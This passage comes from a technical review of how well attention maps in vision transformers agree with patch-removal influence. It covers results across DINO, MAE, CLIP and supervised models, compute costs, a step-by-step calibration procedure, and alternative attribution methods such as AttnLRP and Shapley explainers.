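The experiment concerns the contributions of parts, which are computed without the class token's attention weights. The classifier averages a part's final patch tokens and compares the result with a learned prototype for the class. In terms of the removal formula, the experiment tests whether the evidence found at a location came from that location, an assumption that attention maps also depend on. One could reasonably expect isolation to help attention maps too, but Tomczyk and colleagues didn't measure that, and a part is much larger than a single patch.

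Mixing is also strong in base-size networks, however they were trained. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) predicted facial attributes from the tokens of the relevant part of the face, then from the tokens of other parts, and took the difference in mean average precision (maximum 1). A large difference means that each part's tokens mainly describe that part.

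| Training | Full image | Isolated parts |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| DINOv2 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.061 | 0.241 |

When the network processed the whole image, the wrong part of the face predicted an attribute almost as well as the right one. DINO kept the parts no more separate than MAE did, so unusually local patch tokens can't explain why its attention correlates strongly with the effect of removing tokens. The table doesn't include an ordinary supervised network, and the results show what the tokens contain, not what a prediction uses.

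DINO can have both a high correlation and heavy mixing between patches, because information that moves from a dog's ear to its paw stays inside the box and needn't affect A-TSI or M-TSI. Such mixing could still make the attention map highlight the wrong part of the dog.

### Class tokens swapped between images

*Lab Note*, an informal blog post from January 2026, offers some evidence on whether attention maps from layers before the last could substitute for token-removal influence. It covers five base-size networks: a supervised ViT, a distilled version of DeiT, BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP. At a chosen layer, the experiment shuffles the class tokens among 128 images, so each image usually continues through the network with another image's class token.

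Linear classifiers fitted to the class token show that label information builds up in it gradually across layers. Yet shuffling the tokens affected accuracy only in the last few layers. The networks therefore didn't depend on the information in the earlier class tokens, presumably because the class token could collect it again from the patches.

This matters when choosing which layer's attention to use. The class token's attention in layer 4, for example, can affect the prediction only by changing the class token. If another image's class token works just as well after that layer, whatever the layer-4 map highlighted in this image wasn't needed. A map from an early layer may still correlate with token influence, since the class token could attend to the object for unrelated reasons, but the correlation would be indirect. Attention rollout has a related weakness because it uses the class token's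 attention in every layer, including the early ones.

The result also counts against the explanation that the supervised model's correlation is weak because the network finishes collecting information from its patches in the middle layers. If it did, shuffling the class tokens after those layers should have ruined the predictions. Perhaps the class token instead reads, in the late layers, from patches that store information about the whole image. The scattered late-layer maps that Walmer and colleagues found would then show where the network stores information, which may not be the patches it came from, the ones that removal would identify. Nobody has tested this directly.

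The results also depend on the readout. The CLIP classifier in the post averages the patch tokens, and shuffling CLIP's class tokens made little difference at any layer. For DINOv2 and DeiT, shuffling the class tokens in the last layer reduced accuracy to chance only after the experimenter disabled the classifier's other inputs.

The post is a laboratory note that presents its main results as graphs, uses subsets of ImageNet, and includes neither the original DINO nor MAE. It cites Huang and Chang's 2025 study of object counting, in which the class token also affected the output only in late layers. The class token of a giant network approaches its final state early, so such a network might behave differently, and the best layer for an attention map may depend on model size.

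## Choosing and checking a cheap proxy

Even within one network, attention can be a good enough proxy for some purposes and useless for others. For example, an attention map may rank the most influential patches highest but still give a poor estimate of how much a prediction depends on the background. For some purposes, no attention map will work, however the network was trained. Removal also takes less compute than it first appears to, so many projects don't need a proxy. For those that do, a test on about 200 images gives a fairly good estimate of how closely attention agrees with removal in a particular network.

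### Four uses of a map

The ImageNet comparison by Kang and colleagues concerned the first use, ranking images by how much the model relies on the background. This requires a score that can be compared across images, such as A-TSI, the ratio of background to object scores, so the sizes of the attention weights matter as well as their order. For DINO, the attention-based and removal-based versions of A-TSI had a correlation of 0.81. If both versions were normally distributed, the tenth of images with the highest attention-based A-TSI would include about 56% of the images that removal would pick. With the supervised model's correlation of 0.23, it would include about 18%, compared with 10% by chance.

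Finding the few most influential patches in an image is less demanding, because only the top of the ranking has to be right. Attention can provide a shortlist. Removing each of the 20 most attended patches in turn takes 21 runs instead of 197 and gives exact influence scores for those 20. The only possible error is missing an influential patch that gets little attention.

Explaining why a model chose one class over another requires a map that changes with the class, which plain attention can't provide. With two classes, the probabilities sum to one, so any probability that one class loses goes to the other, and the two influence maps are exact opposites. An attention map that has a correlation of 0.8 with one must have a correlation of −0.8 with the other. With more classes, let $\rho$ be the correlation between the influence maps for classes A and B, and let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be attention's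 correlations with each. Then

$$r_A + r_B \le \sqrt{2(1+\rho)}$$

If the two influence maps are unrelated, no single map can have a correlation above 0.71 with both.

How much class information helps depends on the images. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) developed a variant of attention rollout that keeps only unusually high weights, and a second version that also uses gradients for a chosen class. They deleted parts of each image from most to least important, then in reverse order, and scored each map by the difference between the two results (higher is better). On ImageNet, where most photographs have one main object, adding class information raised the score only from 8.05 to 8.33. On SALICON, where photographs often contain several objects, it raised the score from 0.075 to 0.3.

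The last use is finding patches that count against a class, which requires a map with negative values. Attention weights are never negative, and low attention doesn't identify these patches either. In the single-layer formula, a patch's influence shrinks towards zero as its attention does, so the least attended patches tend to have little effect in either direction. A heavily attended patch can also count against a class, as the dog's face did for "tennis ball" in the earlier example.

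### When removal takes too long

Removing each patch in turn from the 38,775 images of the ImageNet comparison takes about 7.6 million runs per model, while attention takes 38,775. At the speed Caron and colleagues reported for ViT-B/16, patch removal would take 6.8 hours and attention two minutes. Many projects can spare one night of computing, but the time becomes a problem when the work has to be repeated. Twenty checkpoints from one training run would take almost six days.

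A proxy is useful mainly for scoring every image individually, because an average can be estimated by measuring A-TSI directly on a random sample. DINO's A-TSI has a standard deviation of 0.19 across correctly classified images, so the average over 1,000 random ones has a standard error of about 0.006. Measuring that many images takes roughly ten minutes and is easily precise enough to distinguish DINO's average of 0.33 from the supervised model's 0.54.

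For a single image, removal takes about 0.6 seconds at the same speed, if the graphics card processes the runs in large batches. Batching is easy when every run removes one patch, because the sequences all have the same length, but harder when the runs remove different numbers of patches. The attention blocking that Covert and colleagues used avoids this problem because it keeps every token in the sequence. If the classifier averages the patch tokens, the average must also exclude the removed patches.

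Removing patches in two-by-two blocks instead of one at a time reduces the number of runs per image from 197 to 50. It also removes together some neighbouring patches that can replace one another. However, the map is coarser, and blocks may cut across objects. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues instead group patches with similar features into 16 to 128 regions. Their method for predicting removal effects worked better with these regions than with random rectangles or a regular grid.

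Measuring reliance on the background could take as few as three runs per image: one with the whole image, one without the background and one without the object. All 38,775 images would then take about six minutes. This method measures the effect of the whole background instead of the average effect of its patches, so the results can differ from A-TSI. It also leaves large gaps in the image, so the classifier may first need fine-tuning on images with missing patches.

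### A calibration procedure

If a project does need a proxy, comparing it with removal on a small sample takes little time:

1. Fix the layer, the way of combining the heads and the treatment of the class token's attention to itself. Check in the code that the classifier uses the class token. The choice of heads can matter a great deal. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, scored maps by the insertion area minus the deletion area. Using only the quarter of heads with the most concentrated attention raised the score by 0.26 on average compared with using all of them, and using the least concentrated quarter lowered it by 0.09. Anyone who tries several layers or heads should choose between them on one set of images and test the winner on another, or the result will be too optimistic.
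2. Draw 200 images at random from the data on which the proxy will be used. Include images that the model gets wrong if the proxy will have to score such images too. Run removal on all of them, which takes 39,400 runs, or about two minutes at the speed above. Save the scores and probabilities for every class, since the same runs produce them all.
3. Within each image, compute the rank correlation between attention and influence across the 196 patches. Also count how many of the ten most influential patches are among the ten most attended (chance gives about half a patch). For a shortlist of 20, count how many of the ten it contains, where chance gives about one. If the aim is to rank images, correlate the image scores as well.
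4. Repeat the comparison with a map that is highest in the centre of every image, and with shuffled maps, so that each image gets the attention map of another. These controls show how much agreement comes from the usual position of objects in photographs. On ImageNet, Ayyar and colleagues found that a centre map scored 1.26, compared with 0.02 for a random map and 8.69 for the best method. Shuffling the patches within a map is a weaker control, because it also destroys the smoothness of real maps and so makes chance correlations look smaller than they are.
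5. Report the average, the standard deviation and the worst cases, and look at the images with the lowest agreement. They may have something in common, such as small objects or two labelled objects.
6. Repeat the test for every new checkpoint, dataset and round of fine-tuning.

If the correlations within images have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average over 200 images is $0.2/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.014. An average of 0.60 would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.63, which is precise enough for most decisions. But this interval doesn't measure how reliable the map is for a single image. If the correlations are normally distributed, about one image in six will have a correlation below 0.40, and one in 44 below 0.20. The sample can also miss rare failures. A problem that affects 1% of images has a 13% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200.

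The last step matters because a good result may not carry over even to a closely related network, as the failures of attention maps in the largest DINOv2 models suggest. Retraining only the classifier may also change the result. *How to Probe* (2025) tested many explanation methods on networks with supervised, self-supervised and image-text pretraining. How the classification layer was trained affected the quality of the explanations much more than the pretraining method did, even though this layer held less than 10% of the parameters. This makes it more plausible that differences between classifiers contributed to the gap between DINO and MAE, although the study didn't compare attention with removal.

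How much agreement is enough depends on the use. A proxy that finds half of the relevant images may save a lot of work for someone who will look through the selected images anyway. A shortlist meant to catch watermarks should contain nearly all of the most influential patches. Even a high average correlation isn't enough to show that a model doesn't rely on the background, since attention may fail on exactly the images where the model does. For any use, attention should clearly outperform both control maps on the same images.

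### Alternatives to plain attention

Contribution weights are the smallest change to plain attention. With $o$ for the output of an attention head, Cunningham and Muça Cirone define the contribution of token $k$ as

$$c_k = \frac{a_k\,(v_k \cdot o)}{\lVert o \rVert^2}$$

The weights sum to one and can be negative, and computing them takes a single run without gradients. They did better than raw attention in removal tests on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the method should work for vision transformers in principle, but did not test any.

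Their removal method sets a token's value vector to zero and leaves the other attention weights unchanged, whereas dropping a patch makes the other weights grow. In a single head, dropping token $k$ shortens the output along its original direction by a fraction $(c_k - a_k)/(1 - a_k)$. A token with attention $a_k = 0.5$ and contribution weight $c_k = 0.4$ appears to support the output, but dropping it makes the output 20% longer in that direction.

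The sign of a contribution weight is also relative to the head's output $o$, not to a class. Replacing $o$ with the classifier's vector for a class, and accounting for the growth of the other weights when a token is removed, gives the single-layer removal formula again. That formula produces a signed map for each class from one run, but it still omits information the class token received in earlier layers.

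Another option is to learn a weight for each head from removal experiments, as Kang, Han and colleagues did. They found much the same improvement over averaged attention in all four vision-language models they tested. Each model needed its own weights, and learning them took about 4.5 hours on one graphics card, using 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each. The weights also worked best on the type of task they were learned on, such as mathematics or documents. Rank correlations with the actual effects of removal were 0.70 to 0.74 on that type and 0.53 to 0.65 on the others.

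ViT-B/16 would need only 144 such head weights, one for each head in each layer. The 200 calibration images provide 39,200 token influences, which is probably enough for a first attempt at fitting the weights on half of the images and testing them on the rest. For a given image, the weighted attention would still produce the same map for every class unless each class had its own set of weights. Language models avoid this problem because they compute attention separately for each word they generate.

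The learned Shapley explainer, which had the best deletion scores in the tests by Covert and colleagues, solves the class problem by giving every patch a signed score for each class. It estimates Shapley values rather than single-patch influence, and was about as accurate as a standard sampling method with 120,000 runs per image. Training took about 19 hours on two graphics cards for the ten classes of ImageNette and 60 hours for the X-rays, and every new classifier needs its own explainer. In 19 hours on two cards, single-patch removal could process more than 200,000 images at the speed used above. An explainer is therefore a poor way to save time on a dataset the size of ImageNet's validation set, but it could be worthwhile for a system that processes millions of images.

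Relevance propagation needs no training. It starts from the score of one class and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the inputs of each operation according to fixed rules. A recent version, AttnLRP, adds rules for attention. Ayyar and colleagues timed it at 0.09 seconds per image on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.011 for attention rollout. Buratti and colleagues report that it takes 67 billion arithmetic operations per map, while the random removals of RISE take about 2,100 times as many. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) also assigns relevance to the position vectors, which improved one removal test by an average of 3.97 points across three sizes of DeiT, a supervised vision transformer. Including the position vectors makes sense for predicting token influence, because dropping a patch removes its position vector along with its content.

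| Method | Preparation | Cost per image | Separate map for each class | Negative scores | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | None | 1 run | No | No | Supervised, DINO and MAE ViT-B/16 |
| Contribution weights | None | 1 run | No | Yes, but not for a class | 4 language models |
| Learned head weights | 64,000 runs | 1 run | Not in a standard ViT | Possible | 4 vision-language models |
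| Learned Shapley explainer | 19–60 hours on 2 cards | 1 run of the explainer | Yes | Yes | Supervised ViTs |
| AttnLRP | None | About 4 runs' worth | Yes | Yes | Supervised ViTs, DINO, vision-language models |
| Single-patch removal | None | 197 runs | Yes, all from the same runs | Yes | Supervised, DINO and MAE ViT-B/16 |

A method can produce a separate map for each class and still be inaccurate. GradCAM does this, but its indices correlated poorly with removal in all three models of the ImageNet comparison. Covert and colleagues also tested maps for the nine incorrect classes of each ImageNette image by adding patches in order of importance. An older form of relevance propagation scored 0.004, no better than the 0.005 of a random order, while the Shapley explainer scored 0.093. GradSkip, proposed by Buratti and colleagues, makes a map for each class but uses absolute values throughout,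 so it can't identify patches that count against a class.

AttnLRP did best of the methods Ayyar and colleagues tested on ImageNet, but was among the worst in the tests by Buratti and colleagues, where it scored 0.29 on ViT-Base against 0.45 for GradSkip. Both groups used 5,000 ImageNet images and a base-size network, so the difference probably comes from details of the tests or implementations. In the vision-language models, AttnLRP predicted the effects of removing regions about as well as the learned head weights, with rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.71, but took about a hundred times as long. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformers.

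Apart from GradCAM, none of these alternatives seems to have been compared with token influence across supervised, DINO and MAE models. *DAVE* (2026) applies AttnLRP and several other methods to a DINO ViT-B/16 and three supervised networks, but compares the training methods only through example images. The calibration sample could allow this comparison with little extra computation, because its token influences can serve as the standard for any number of methods. At 0.09 seconds per image, adding AttnLRP would take 18 seconds.
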